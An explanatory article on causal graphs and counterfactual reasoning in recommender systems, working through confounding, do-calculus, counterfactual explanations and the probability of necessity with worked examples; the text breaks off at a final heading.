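# Causal graphs and counterfactuals in recommender systems and other complex machine-learning systems

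## Recommender systems, confounders and what-if questions

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (films, products, posts, advertisements) to show each user, usually with models that learn from past behaviour. Video platforms, online shops and search engines use them, and their operators often face questions about things that did not happen. For example, would this customer have bought the camera without the recommendation, or would last month's clicks have gone up under the new ranking model? A statement about what would have happened under a condition that did not hold is called a counterfactual.

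The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed one of the two standard frameworks for reasoning about counterfactuals. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and adds an equation for each variable. This framework is hard to apply to a large recommender system because much of what influences users' behavior is unmeasured, and what the system shows users affects the data it later learns from. How well the framework works here depends on which of at least three kinds of what-if question someone is asking.

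### One turn of a recommender

*Recommendations as treatments* (Joachims, London and colleagues, 2021) introduces the basic notation with the example of a streaming service that suggests one film each time a user logs in. The context, written x, consists of who the user is, what they have watched and the time of day. Given this context, a model scores every candidate film. In matrix factorisation, a classic design described in the survey *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), the model holds one list of numbers for each user and another for each film. The score is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), so a film scores high when its numbers line up with the user's. Other designs feed attributes of the user and the film into a neural network that estimates the probability of a click.

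What appears on the screen depends on both the scores and the policy, the rule the system uses to pick what to show in a given context. A policy is usually written π(a | x), the probability that policy π takes action a (shows film a) in context x. A policy that always shows the top-scoring film gives that film probability 1 and every other film 0. A more exploratory policy might show the top film nine times in ten and otherwise pick at random from the rest. Many real systems fill a whole page at once, so the action is an ordered list, or slate. In search advertising, the engine multiplies the estimated click probability by the advertiser's bid before it ranks the ads.

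The system then converts the user's response into a number r, the reward, for instance 1 if the user watched the film to the end and 0 if not. It adds a row to the log with the context, the film and the reward. A well-kept log also includes the propensity, which is the probability with which the policy chose the film it showed. Once the log has enough rows, engineers retrain the model on them and deploy the new version. That version makes the next round of choices, so the system's outputs feed back into its inputs, forming a feedback loop.

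Such logs can run to billions of rows and still lack much of the data an analyst needs. Users can respond only to what the system shows them. If the log has no row for a given user and a given thriller, the user may dislike thrillers, or the service may never have offered one, and as Gao and colleagues point out, an analyst cannot tell which from the data. The responses are also noisy. The same survey cites an experiment in which only 60% of users gave a film the same rating when they rated it a second time. The rows are also concentrated on the items the old policy favoured. Joachims and colleagues imagine a policy that favoured superhero blockbusters. An analyst who tests new policies on its log may wrongly conclude that the best ones also favour superhero films, and may never discover that a user would have much preferred a Scandinavian thriller.

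### Confounding, with kidney stones

Medicine supplies the standard illustration of how records of past choices mislead. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, looked back at 1,052 patients with kidney stones. Of these, 350 had open surgery and another 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole procedure. The study counted a treatment as successful if, three months later, the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a paper about the ad engine of Microsoft's search site Bing, reproduce the results to warn designers of learning systems about their own data:

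| | Treatment A: open surgery | Treatment B: keyhole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |

Treatment B does better overall, but it does worse both among patients with small stones and among patients with large ones. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

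Each overall rate is a weighted average of the two rates below it, and the weights differ greatly between the two columns because doctors kept open surgery mostly for the hard cases. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) reports that 270 of the 357 patients with small stones had the keyhole procedure, while 263 of the 343 with large stones had open surgery. So about three quarters of the patients behind treatment A's 78% had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of those behind treatment B's 83%. Small stones are easier to treat by either method, so treatment B's larger share of them raised its overall rate.

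A fair comparison of the treatments uses the same mix of patients for both. Small stones made up 51% of the 700 cases. Weighting the small-stone rate by 51% and the large-stone rate by 49% gives about 83% for treatment A and about 78% for treatment B, almost exactly the reverse of the figures in the top row. A hospital that read only the top row and moved everyone to treatment B should expect about 78%, not 83%.

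The pooled and divided tables both contain correct counts. An online note by Léon Bottou, *Confounding*, traces the preference for the divided table to the assumption that success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure, and that this dependence stays the same when doctors change how they choose between procedures. If that holds, the success rates within each stone size carry over to a hospital with a new rule for choosing, but the pooled rates do not, because they depend on the old rule.

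Stone size is a confounder here, a factor that influences both which treatment a patient receives and how the patient fares, and so distorts the apparent effect of the treatment. In a recommender, a confounder influences both what the system shows and how the user responds. An exact definition is harder to give. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) rejects several definitions, including one that counts any pre-treatment variable whose inclusion changes the estimate. It starts instead from sets of pre-treatment variables that remove the bias when researchers compare only patients who match on all of them. Such a set is minimal if dropping any variable brings the bias back, and a confounder is a member of at least one minimal set. Other variables can reduce the bias but never help to eliminate it, and the paper calls these "surrogate confounders". For example, if a user's taste drives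 both recommendations and clicks, and age matters only as a rough sign of taste, then age is a surrogate confounder.

Dividing the data is sometimes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) distinguishes confounders from mediators, the variables through which a cause produces its effect, and gives the example of contraceptive pills and thrombosis. The pill promotes blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Comparing pregnant women only with other pregnant women would leave this protection out of the pill's net effect. An analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, because a mediator could produce any table that a confounder could. Deciding whether to divide the data therefore requires knowledge of what causes what, which a causal graph records.

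### What randomisation fixes

Even with the right graph, dividing the data by stone size adjusts only for stone size. *Confounding* mentions another factor, the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could easily have influenced the choice of treatment and certainly could have affected the result. The published table doesn't include it, so nobody can tell from these data whether accounting for it would reverse the conclusion a second time.

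Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which treatment each patient gets. Patients with small stones then make up roughly the same share of both groups, the two weighted averages use the same weights, and the reversal cannot happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that such a reversal is impossible if the third variable has no correlation with the treatment. The great advantage of a coin toss is that it requires no list of confounders. Its result does not depend on the size of the stone, the surgeon's experience or any factor that no one thought to record, so in a large enough trial all of these balance out between the groups.

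The toss doesn't have to be fair, either. A hospital could randomly assign 80% of small-stone patients and 30% of large-stone patients to the keyhole procedure. Stone size would then be the only patient characteristic that affects the treatment, so an analyst would need to adjust only for stone size. This matters for recommenders because their policies often choose partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the context. If the log contains everything used to set those probabilities, the user's unrecorded mood can have influenced the choice only through what the log already shows.

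Websites can run a randomized experiment called an A/B test, in which the operator randomly assigns users to the old system or the new one and compares the results. Bottou and colleagues describe such tests on an ad engine as slow and expensive, because each proposed change must be fully implemented and a test typically takes a couple of months. This is a reason to look for answers in existing logs instead.

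### The outcomes nobody sees

A second notation, from the statistician Donald Rubin's potential-outcome framework, makes it easier to say what a log lacks. Write Y(a) for the outcome that would occur if the system took action a, and Yᵢ(a) for that outcome in one particular event i, say one visit by one user. Every visit has a Y for each film the service might show. Here is an invented log of four visits, with 1 for a film watched to the end:

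| Visit | Film shown | Y(superhero) | Y(thriller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superhero | 1 | ? |
| 2 | superhero | 0 | ? |
| 3 | thriller | ? | 1 |
| 4 | superhero | 1 | ? |

The effect of showing the thriller instead of the superhero film on visit 1 is Y₁(thriller) − Y₁(superhero), but only one of these two outcomes is observed. Every row has the same gap, so more data only add more rows with a missing outcome. Showing the thriller to the same user the next evening does not fill the gap, because that is a separate event and the user has already seen the superhero film.

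Averages are easier to estimate. E[Y(a)] is the average outcome if every event had received action a, and E[Y | a] is the average over the events that did receive it. People usually want E[Y(a)], but the average that can be computed directly from the log is E[Y | a]. Confounding makes the two differ. For the keyhole procedure, E[Y | B] is 83%, while E[Y(B)] is about 78% if stone size was the only confounder. If a coin toss decides each patient's treatment, the two agree, apart from sampling error, because the patients who get treatment B are a random sample of all the patients.

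Writing Yᵢ(a) means assuming that the outcome of event i depends on the action in that event and not on what the system did in the others. That seems safe enough for kidney stones, but it is a simplification for a service whose users come back every evening.

Gao and colleagues report Pearl's view that his framework and Rubin's are logically equivalent, so a result in one translates into the other. In practice, Rubin's potential outcomes framework can be used without a causal graph, whereas Pearl's method computes counterfactuals from the graph and its equations.

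### Three what-if questions

Suppose that one evening the streaming service showed a user named Maria a superhero film, and she closed the app. Would she have stayed and watched the horror film *Midsommar* if the service had offered it? This is a single-case question about one Yᵢ(a), for one person on one occasion, and an average does not settle it. Even if 30% of users with Maria's history watch *Midsommar* when the service suggests it, we don't know whether she is one of them. Questions of credit and blame tend to take this form, such as whether a particular recommendation led someone to a purchase they regret.

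The service's engineers are more likely to ask about March as a whole. What share of visits would have ended with a finished film if a different policy, one with more room for thrillers, had been choosing all month? In the notation of Joachims and colleagues the target is

U(π) = E over contexts x, and over actions a drawn from π(a | x), of r(x, a),

that is, the average reward when the same contexts arrive and the new policy π does the choosing. This is a fixed-behaviour question, because it holds the users to the habits they had in March. Bottou and colleagues put the condition into the question itself: how would the system have performed with another model "without incurring user or advertiser reactions"? No real company could change its model and forbid everyone to react. They argue that this does no harm, since a counterfactual supposes something that did not happen anyway, and one more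 such supposition is allowed. They also note that averages of this kind avoid the conceptual subtleties of single-case counterfactuals, and that randomised experiments can measure them.

The owners may care more about the long-run question of how much people would watch if the service adopted the thriller-friendly policy and kept it until users, advertisers and retrained models had adapted. Fans of Nordic crime might log in more often, and others might leave. The models would retrain on what the remaining audience watched, and the recommendations would shift again. Bottou and colleagues study a restricted version of this question, in which the change is small and the system settles into a new equilibrium before anyone measures the effect.

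The last two questions can have opposite answers for the same change. An ad engine that puts more ads on each page may well earn more per page as long as people keep clicking as they did before. But Bottou and colleagues observe that too many irrelevant ads can train users to ignore ads altogether or drive them to a competing site, in which case the same change loses money.

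## How Pearl's framework computes a counterfactual

In Pearl's framework, working out whether a user would have bought a camera without the recommendation requires a model of what causes recommendations and purchases. An invented online shop with three yes-or-no variables can illustrate each step. U is 1 if a user is interested in photography, which half of users are. X is 1 if the shop recommends the camera to that user, and Y is 1 if the user buys it.

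The shop gauges interest from browsing history, keeps it in the log, and recommends the camera with probability 0.8 to interested users and 0.2 to the rest. Interested users buy with probability 0.5 if they see the recommendation and 0.4 if they don't. For the others the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. On average, 1,000 users behave like this:

| | Saw the recommendation | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
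| Interested users | 200 of 400 bought (50%) | 40 of 100 bought (40%) |
| Other users | 20 of 100 bought (20%) | 40 of 400 bought (10%) |
| All users | 220 of 500 bought (44%) | 80 of 500 bought (16%) |

The bottom row has a gap of 28 percentage points, although the recommendation raises the chance of buying by only 10 points in each group. The other 18 points come from interest, which is a confounder.

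### The model and its graph

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as a package of four things: background variables whose values come from outside the model, variables whose values the model determines, a function for each of these determined variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The shop's background variables are U and two random numbers, N_X and N_Y. Each random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither depends on the other or on U. The functions are

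X = 1 if N_X < 0.2 + 0.6U, and otherwise 0

Y = 1 if N_Y < 0.1 + 0.1X + 0.3U, and otherwise 0.

For an interested user who sees the recommendation, the purchase threshold is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, so N_Y falls below it half the time. The same calculation for the other three combinations of interest and recommendation gives the other three purchase rates in the table.

N_X is a number that the shop's server draws when it decides what to show. N_Y stands for everything else that affects the purchase, such as the user's bank balance or a friend's advice, and nobody can look it up.

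Each equation runs in one direction, from causes to effect. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease and its symptom. We can rearrange the symptom's equation to solve for the disease, but curing the symptom still won't cure the disease. The causal graph shows this direction but not the numbers. It has an arrow into each variable from every variable that its function uses, so the shop's graph is U → X, U → Y and X → Y. If two variables share an unrecorded background factor, analysts usually draw a dashed two-headed arrow between them.

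Most of the graph's assumptions are in the arrows it leaves out, because a missing arrow rules out an effect, while an arrow allows for one whose size can be estimated from the data. The shop's graph has no arrow from X to U, which amounts to assuming that seeing the recommendation does not make anyone interested in photography. This assumption is reasonable for a single visit but doubtful over a year of visits.

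### Setting a variable with do(x)

The operation do(X = 1) replaces the function for X with the constant 1 and leaves the rest of the model alone. In the graph, this deletes the arrow from U to X, because interest no longer has any say in who sees the recommendation. Of the users in the log who saw it, 80% were interested. Under do(X = 1) everyone sees it, so the share is 50%, and the purchase rate is

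P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35.

The same sum for do(X = 0) gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The recommendation therefore adds 10 percentage points on average, about a third of the raw gap.

A shop would more often replace one policy with another than show everyone the same thing. Bareinboim and colleagues describe extensions of do(x) that replace the function for X with a new rule, possibly a random one. Suppose the shop ignores interest and recommends the camera to a random half of its users. It then sells to 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 25% = 30% of them. The old policy also sold to 30% (300 of 1,000), so aiming the recommendation at interested users did not increase sales. Interested users buy more cameras than other users do, but the recommendation raises their chance of buying no more than it raises anyone else's.

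These calculations assume that the function for Y stays the same when the function for X changes, a property that Pearl calls autonomy. In the shop example, this means that users respond to a recommendation in the same way whatever rule the shop uses to decide who gets it. If users noticed that everyone now got the camera recommendation and began to ignore it, the 35% figure would be too high.

### The back-door adjustment formula

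These calculations used the equations, which a real shop does not have. Bareinboim and colleagues consider it "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings to recover a full structural causal model. But the graph and the log are enough to get the 35% and the 25%, through the back-door adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

That is, the formula averages the purchase rates among users with X = x across the levels of Z, weighting each level by its share of the whole population. With Z as interest, the logged rates for users who saw the recommendation are 50% and 20%, and equal weights give 35%. The reweighted kidney-stone rates came from the same formula, with stone size as Z.

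The formula is valid if Z meets the back-door criterion, which has two conditions. First, Z must contain no descendants of X, which are the variables X affects directly or through other variables. Second, Z must block every back-door path, which is any path between X and Y with an arrow pointing into X. The shop's graph has one such path, X ← U → Y, and holding U fixed blocks it.

A set of variables blocks a path if a variable in the set lies on the path and at least one of the path's arrows points away from it. The set also blocks the path if the path contains a collider, a variable where two of the path's arrows meet head to head, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in the set. So a path through a collider is already blocked, and adjusting for the collider opens it. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. If someone reports that at least one coin landed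 tails, and we then learn that the first landed heads, we know that the second landed tails.

Adjusting for everything in the log can introduce bias. Suppose a marketing campaign leads some users to take a premium subscription and also makes the shop more likely to show them the camera. High income leads other users to subscribe and also makes people more likely to buy. The campaign and income are unrelated in the whole population, but among subscribers, those the campaign did not reach are more often rich. Comparing subscribers only with each other therefore creates a link between recommendations and purchases that was not there before. For this reason, Pearl urges great caution about the common habit of conditioning on as many pre-treatment measurements as possible.

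Pearl also shows that if no hidden factor links the causes of different variables, the direct causes of X are a valid Z to adjust for, however complicated the rest of the graph. In a recommender, these causes are the inputs to the policy. As with the hospital's weighted coin toss, the shop can therefore adjust for U and ignore the countless other things that affect purchases, such as income and mood, provided that the log contains everything the policy used.

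### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association concerns what tends to go with what, intervention concerns what would happen if someone set a variable, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened, given what did happen. The shop has an example of each:

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do users who saw the recommendation buy the camera? | 44% |
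| Intervention | How often would users buy it if the shop recommended it to everyone? | 35% |
| Counterfactual | If a user saw the recommendation and bought the camera, how likely is it that they would have bought it anyway? | 77% |

In symbols these are P(Y = 1 | X = 1), P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) and P(Y(0) = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1), where Y(0) is the outcome without the recommendation. A short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, gives retail examples of the first two levels. Sales data can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Predicting what would happen if the shop doubled its prices takes more than sales data, because customers would change what they buy in response. A question can be phrased as a counterfactual and still belong to the intervention level. For example, the answer to "Would sales in March have been higher under another policy?" is an average that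 an experiment could have measured.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level. For almost any structural causal model, there is a second model that matches it on everything at the lower level but differs from it on something at a higher level. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

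The shop example shows the gap between the first two levels if the log leaves out U. The log then records only that half the users saw the recommendation, and that 44% of these and 16% of the others bought the camera. Several models fit these figures. In the original model, the recommendation raises the purchase rate by 10 points. In another, the shop tosses a fair coin to decide who sees the recommendation, which raises the rate by the full 28 points. In a third, the recommendation has no effect and a hidden factor accounts for the whole difference. Adding more rows to the log would not show which effect is the true one. The theorem's proof shows that association-level data never settle every question about interventions.

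Experiments, the second level, fully determine counterfactuals, the third, only in unusual models. In one such model, a fair coin determines X, and Y copies X. Experiments reveal everything about this model because there is no randomness in how Y responds to X. Bareinboim and colleagues give a more ordinary example, with two models of a drug that produce the same results in every possible experiment but give opposite answers to whether a patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it.

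The theorem still allows causal conclusions from logs, but they require information that the data can't supply. In Pearl's framework, the graph supplies it. Together with a log that includes U, the graph rules out the two rival models of the shop and leaves 10 points as the only possible average effect. A question is identified when the data and assumptions allow only one answer.

### What do-calculus can and cannot derive

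Back-door adjustment is one way to rewrite an expression containing do(x) so that an analyst can compute it from a log. In 1995 Pearl published a more general method, do-calculus, which has three rules for rewriting such expressions. In the rules below, X, Y, Z and W are non-overlapping sets of variables, and Y and Z are "separated" when X and W together block every path between them.

- Rule 1 drops an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y and Z are separated in the graph without the arrows into X.
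- Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if Y and Z are separated in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- Rule 3 drops an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y and Z are separated in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into those members of Z that have no directed path to W once the arrows into X are gone.

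For the shop, the derivation starts by splitting the target according to interest:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | do(x), u) P(u | do(x)).

Rule 3 turns P(u | do(x)) into P(u), since setting the recommendation does not change who is interested. Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), u) into P(y | x, u), since among users with the same interest, the distribution of Y is the same whether the old policy or an outside intervention chose the recommendation. The result is the back-door formula. The same rules also yield formulas, such as front-door adjustment, for graphs where no back-door adjustment works. Front-door adjustment uses a variable on the path from X to Y.

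If an analyst cannot derive a formula with the rules, the analyst may have missed a derivation or the log may not contain the answer. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, proved that do-calculus is complete for effects of the form P(y | do(x), z), given the graph and the joint distribution of all the recorded variables. This means that if any method can identify such an effect from these inputs, some sequence of the three rules, together with ordinary probability, produces a formula for it. Their proof includes an algorithm that either finds a formula or returns a pattern in the graph, called a hedge, which proves that none exists. The simplest case without a formula has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of both, as in the shop example when U is missing from the log.

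This completeness applies when nothing is assumed about the form of the equations. An analyst who assumes, say, that they are linear can sometimes identify an effect that the graph alone does not identify. Completeness also does not make it easy to check a formula that somebody else proposes. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) points out that deriving one formula for an effect does not determine whether the rules can also produce another.

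Later work extended the completeness result to certain combinations of observational and experimental data. Earlier researchers had proved completeness through particular algorithms without ever giving a general definition of it. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) gives a general definition and confirms that the main earlier results satisfy it. It then shows that do-calculus is not complete for "universal identifiability", where the available data can be any collection of observational and experimental distributions, including tables that each cover only some of the variables.

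Their counterexample has four recorded variables, A, B, C and D. A hidden factor influences A and B, A influences C, and B influences D. The analyst has three separate tables, one for A with B, one for A with D and one for B with C, and wants to know how C and D vary together. Kivva and colleagues prove that the three tables always determine the answer. The analyst can find it by solving a set of linear equations, and if the equations have many solutions, they all give the same answer.

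They then consider a version in which each variable takes the value 1 or −1, and three numbers give the strength of the links: c for A with B, a for A with C, and b for B with D. The analyst can compute c, cb and ca from the tables, and needs cab. If c is not zero, cab equals (ca × cb) / c. If c is zero, C and D are independent and cab is zero, but the formula divides by zero. Do-calculus and the rules of probability produce only formulas that use addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and Kivva and colleagues prove that no single formula of this kind works in every case.

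The example is narrow, since it involves no intervention and a person could solve the two-valued version by treating c = 0 separately. The 2008 result still holds for a shop that keeps all its variables in one table. But when a company's data sit in separate tables that nobody can join user by user, the failure of do-calculus to produce a formula no longer proves that the question has no answer.

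### Abduction, action and prediction

The camera buyer's question belongs to the counterfactual level, where what actually happened is part of the evidence. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a bet to show how much this can matter. Someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin toss, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing tails instead of heads has zero effect on average, because both guesses are equally likely to win. But you lost, so the coin must have landed tails, and this time guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

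That reasoning assumes that the coin would have landed the same way whatever you guessed. The essay *What is a counterfactual?* uses a game to show that answering a counterfactual question requires knowing which random draws would stay the same and which would be drawn afresh. Pearl's framework keeps all the background variables the same, so the actual and hypothetical worlds differ only in the variable that someone sets and in whatever follows from it.

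The procedure has three steps. For a user who saw the recommendation and bought the camera, they go as follows.

Abduction uses the evidence to update beliefs about the background variables. Of the 220 users in the table who saw the recommendation and bought, 200 were interested, so the probability that this user is interested is 200/220, or about 91%. Because the user bought, N_Y must have fallen below the threshold, so it lies between 0 and 0.5 if the user is interested and between 0 and 0.2 if not. Within each range, every value remains equally likely.

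The action step replaces the function for X with X = 0, as do(X = 0) did before. The purchase threshold drops to 0.4 for an interested user and to 0.1 for any other user.

Prediction runs the changed model with the updated background variables. An interested user still buys if N_Y is below 0.4. Since N_Y is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, the probability is 0.4/0.5 = 80%. For a user who is not interested it is 0.1/0.2 = 50%. Weighting the two by 200/220 and 20/220 gives

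P(Y(0) = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1) = (200 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.5) / 220 = 170/220 = 0.34/0.44 ≈ 77%.

So there is a 77% chance that this user would have bought the camera anyway, and a 23% chance that the purchase depended on the recommendation. Skipping abduction would have ignored everything known about this user and given 25%, the purchase rate if nobody saw the recommendation. If the shop had a record of this user's interest, the answer would be 80% or 50%.

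A textbook chapter published by Manning says the procedure works for any counterfactual query, but warns that it needs a structural causal model and that errors in the model can make the answers inaccurate. In the shop example, the log shows that 220 of the 500 users who saw the recommendation bought the camera. The graph and the log together show that 170 of the 500 would have bought it without the recommendation: 40% of the 400 interested users and 10% of the other 100. Although this second figure is counterfactual, calculating it doesn't require the model's equations.

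The overlap between these two groups follows from the equation for Y and can't be read from the graph or the log. N_Y is the same with or without the recommendation, and the recommendation can only raise the threshold it is compared with. Anyone who would have bought without the recommendation would therefore also have bought with it, so all 170 must be among the 220. Under a different equation with the same four purchase rates, some of the 170 could be among the 280 who saw the recommendation and did not buy, and the answer for this user would then be lower than 77%. An A/B test would not reveal the overlap either, since it never shows both outcomes for the same user. Wang and colleagues note that randomised experiments in general cannot recover how a person's two potential outcomes depend on each other.

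## What would have happened in a single case

The 77% chance that the camera buyer would have bought anyway came from an equation for purchases, which no real shop has. A real shop does have the equation for what appears on the screen, because its own software makes that choice. So it can often work out exactly whether it would have shown someone the camera if she had never browsed tripods. It is much harder to work out whether she would have bought the camera without seeing it there.

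### Replaying the recommender

To find out what it would have shown a user under a hypothetical change, a service can restore the model and the user's history as they stood at the time of the visit, make the change and run the code again. If the policy chooses partly at random, the rerun needs the same random draws as the original, or a different film might appear by chance. A service that stores the draws, or the seed its random-number generator uses to produce them, can read the background variables from a file instead of inferring them from evidence.

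Counterfactual explanations use this kind of replay to show a user what small change to the input would have changed the recommendation. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the system would not have recommended *Kill Bill* if the user had given *Pulp Fiction* three stars instead of four. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to a user's history that pushes an item out of the top five or ten. In experiments, mostly on ratings from Amazon, Yelp and Netflix, the median search took 11 seconds. The search has to check the whole ranking, because a change that lowers one item's score may lower the others too. When the method required only that the item's score fall below a cutoff, about 30% of the explanations left the item on the list.

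The change can also be to the item. Tan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation*, give the example of a phone that a system ranks first for a certain user with a score of

4.0 × 4.5 (screen) + 5.0 × 3.0 (battery) + 3.0 × 3.0 (price) = 42.

The first number in each product is how much the user cares about that feature, and the second is how well the phone does on it. The screen contributes most to the total, so a method that looks for the best match would credit the screen, even though this phone has the worst screen of those compared. The counterfactual method credits the battery, because lowering its score from 3 to 2.1 is enough to drop the phone from first place. The user cares most about the battery, so a small change in its score affects the total most.

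### Retraining and the rest of the history

"If she had not watched that film" can mean two things in a replay. Černý and colleagues remove the film from the user's history but leave the trained model unchanged. However, the film was probably also in the model's training data. In *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Wang and Li (2022) of ByteDance therefore remove such items from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it still ranks the recommended item first. They use this test to score explanations, and in a study of 400 people the scores correlated closely with human judgments of quality.

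The two versions can disagree. Retraining a large model for every question takes a lot of computation, and Yao and colleagues describe earlier work that avoids it by using influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if certain rows were missing from the training data. Replaying the training exactly would also require the random numbers used to set the model's starting values and shuffle its data.

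Neither version accounts for what the user would have done instead. Someone who had skipped the film might have watched another one that evening and different things all month. Replay deletes one row and keeps all the later ones. Its output is correct for the edited history, but that may not be the history the user would have had. Working out that history requires the user's equation again.

### When the output is sampled

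Reusing the same random draws sounds unambiguous, but there is more than one way to turn a random number into a choice. Suppose a policy picks one of three films with these probabilities, and removing an item from the user's history would change them:

| | Superhero film | Thriller | Horror film |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the actual history | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| With the edited history | 30% | 45% | 25% |

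A simple method divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per film, each as long as that film's probability, and shows the film whose segment contains the random draw. With the original history, the thriller covered 0.50 to 0.80, so if the draw was 0.77, the service showed the thriller. With the edited history, the thriller covers 0.30 to 0.75, and the same draw lands on the horror film. The user would not have seen the thriller, even though the edit raised its probability more than any other film's.

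Another method, the Gumbel-max construction, cannot produce this result. It takes the logarithm of each film's probability, adds a separate random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and shows the film with the highest total. Over many visits it picks each film as often as the simple method does. But if it picks the thriller with the actual history, it must pick the thriller again with the edited one, because the thriller's total rises more than either of the others.

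If the service's code uses the simple method and the draw was recorded, the horror film is the right answer, because the service would have shown that film. The choice of noise model matters when nobody recorded the draws, or when an analyst thinks the answer shouldn't depend on such an arbitrary detail of the code.

Language models raise the same issue because they generate text by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) ask how a given sentence would have read if an altered model had produced it. For each token, they randomly draw noise values from those that would have led the original model to pick that token, then run the altered model with the same noise. In one test, they edited an older model, GPT2-XL, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. The original model had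 written that the museum was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre. The counterfactual version said it was established in Rome in 1108, under Pope Hadrian. The edit was supposed to change only the city, but here it also changed the date and the person named. It often failed to change the city as well. In a set of 75 sentences about the Louvre and Paris, about 45% of the counterfactual versions still mentioned Paris.

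Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's probabilities do not determine this noise model, and they justify it by its long use in research on how people make choices. The choice of noise model affects the results, though. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel-max method always raises the probability of the token that actually appeared. Some of the similarity between an original sentence and its counterfactual therefore comes from the method and would be missing if the altered model generated a sentence from scratch.

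### The probability of necessity

For the user's response there is no code to rerun. The standard measure of whether the recommendation made the difference is the probability of necessity (PN). Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, define it as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

For the camera buyer it was 23%, which is 100% minus the 77%. Epidemiologists use the same quantity to ask whether an exposure caused a particular case of disease, and it also comes up in lawsuits over responsibility.

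Now suppose the shop drops its old policy and tosses a coin to decide who sees the camera. In this trial, 35% of the users who see the recommendation buy, and 25% of the others do. Each user belongs to one of four types, according to what they would do in either case. Here are two ways of dividing 100 users among the types:

| Type | Buys if shown | Buys if not shown | Nobody deterred | A quarter deterred |
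|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | yes | no | 10 | 35 |
| Always buys | yes | yes | 25 | 0 |
| Deterred | no | yes | 0 | 25 |
| Never buys | no | no | 65 | 40 |

In both columns, 35 of every 100 users buy when everyone sees the recommendation, and 25 buy when nobody does. But if nobody is deterred, the recommendation was necessary for 10 of the 35 buyers who saw it, or 29%. If a quarter of users are deterred, it was necessary for all 35.

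The causal graph cannot distinguish the two cases either. In both, X is a coin toss, and Y depends on X and on a random number N between 0 and 1 that stands for everything else about the user. If the recommendation deters nobody, users buy when N is below 0.25 + 0.1X. If it deters a quarter of users, users who see it buy when N is below 0.35, and users who don't see it buy when N is above 0.75.

The data still rule out some answers. In 2000 Jin Tian and Pearl published these bounds:

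max{0, [P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, [P(Y(0) = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)}.

The terms with Y(0) come from an experiment and the others from records of what happened. The bounds are tight, meaning that no narrower range follows from the same data. When a coin toss decides whether a user gets the recommendation, the bounds depend only on the purchase rate with the recommendation, p₁, and the rate without it, p₀. PN is then at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and at most (1 − p₀)/p₁ or 100%, whichever is smaller.

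For the camera this gives 29% to 100%, so the two columns of the table show the two extremes. The lower limit is 29% because at most 25 of the 35 buyers would have bought anyway, so at least 10 would not. The upper limit is below 100% only if p₀ and p₁ add up to more than 100%, and purchase rates are rarely close to that high. A trial can therefore seldom rule out that a recommendation was necessary for every purchase that followed it.

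The bounds also apply to the buyer in the shop's original log. Combining that log with the trial's 25% gives a PN between 23% and 100%. The 77% chance that this user would have bought anyway is therefore the upper limit, and the lower limit is zero.

### Assumptions that give a single answer

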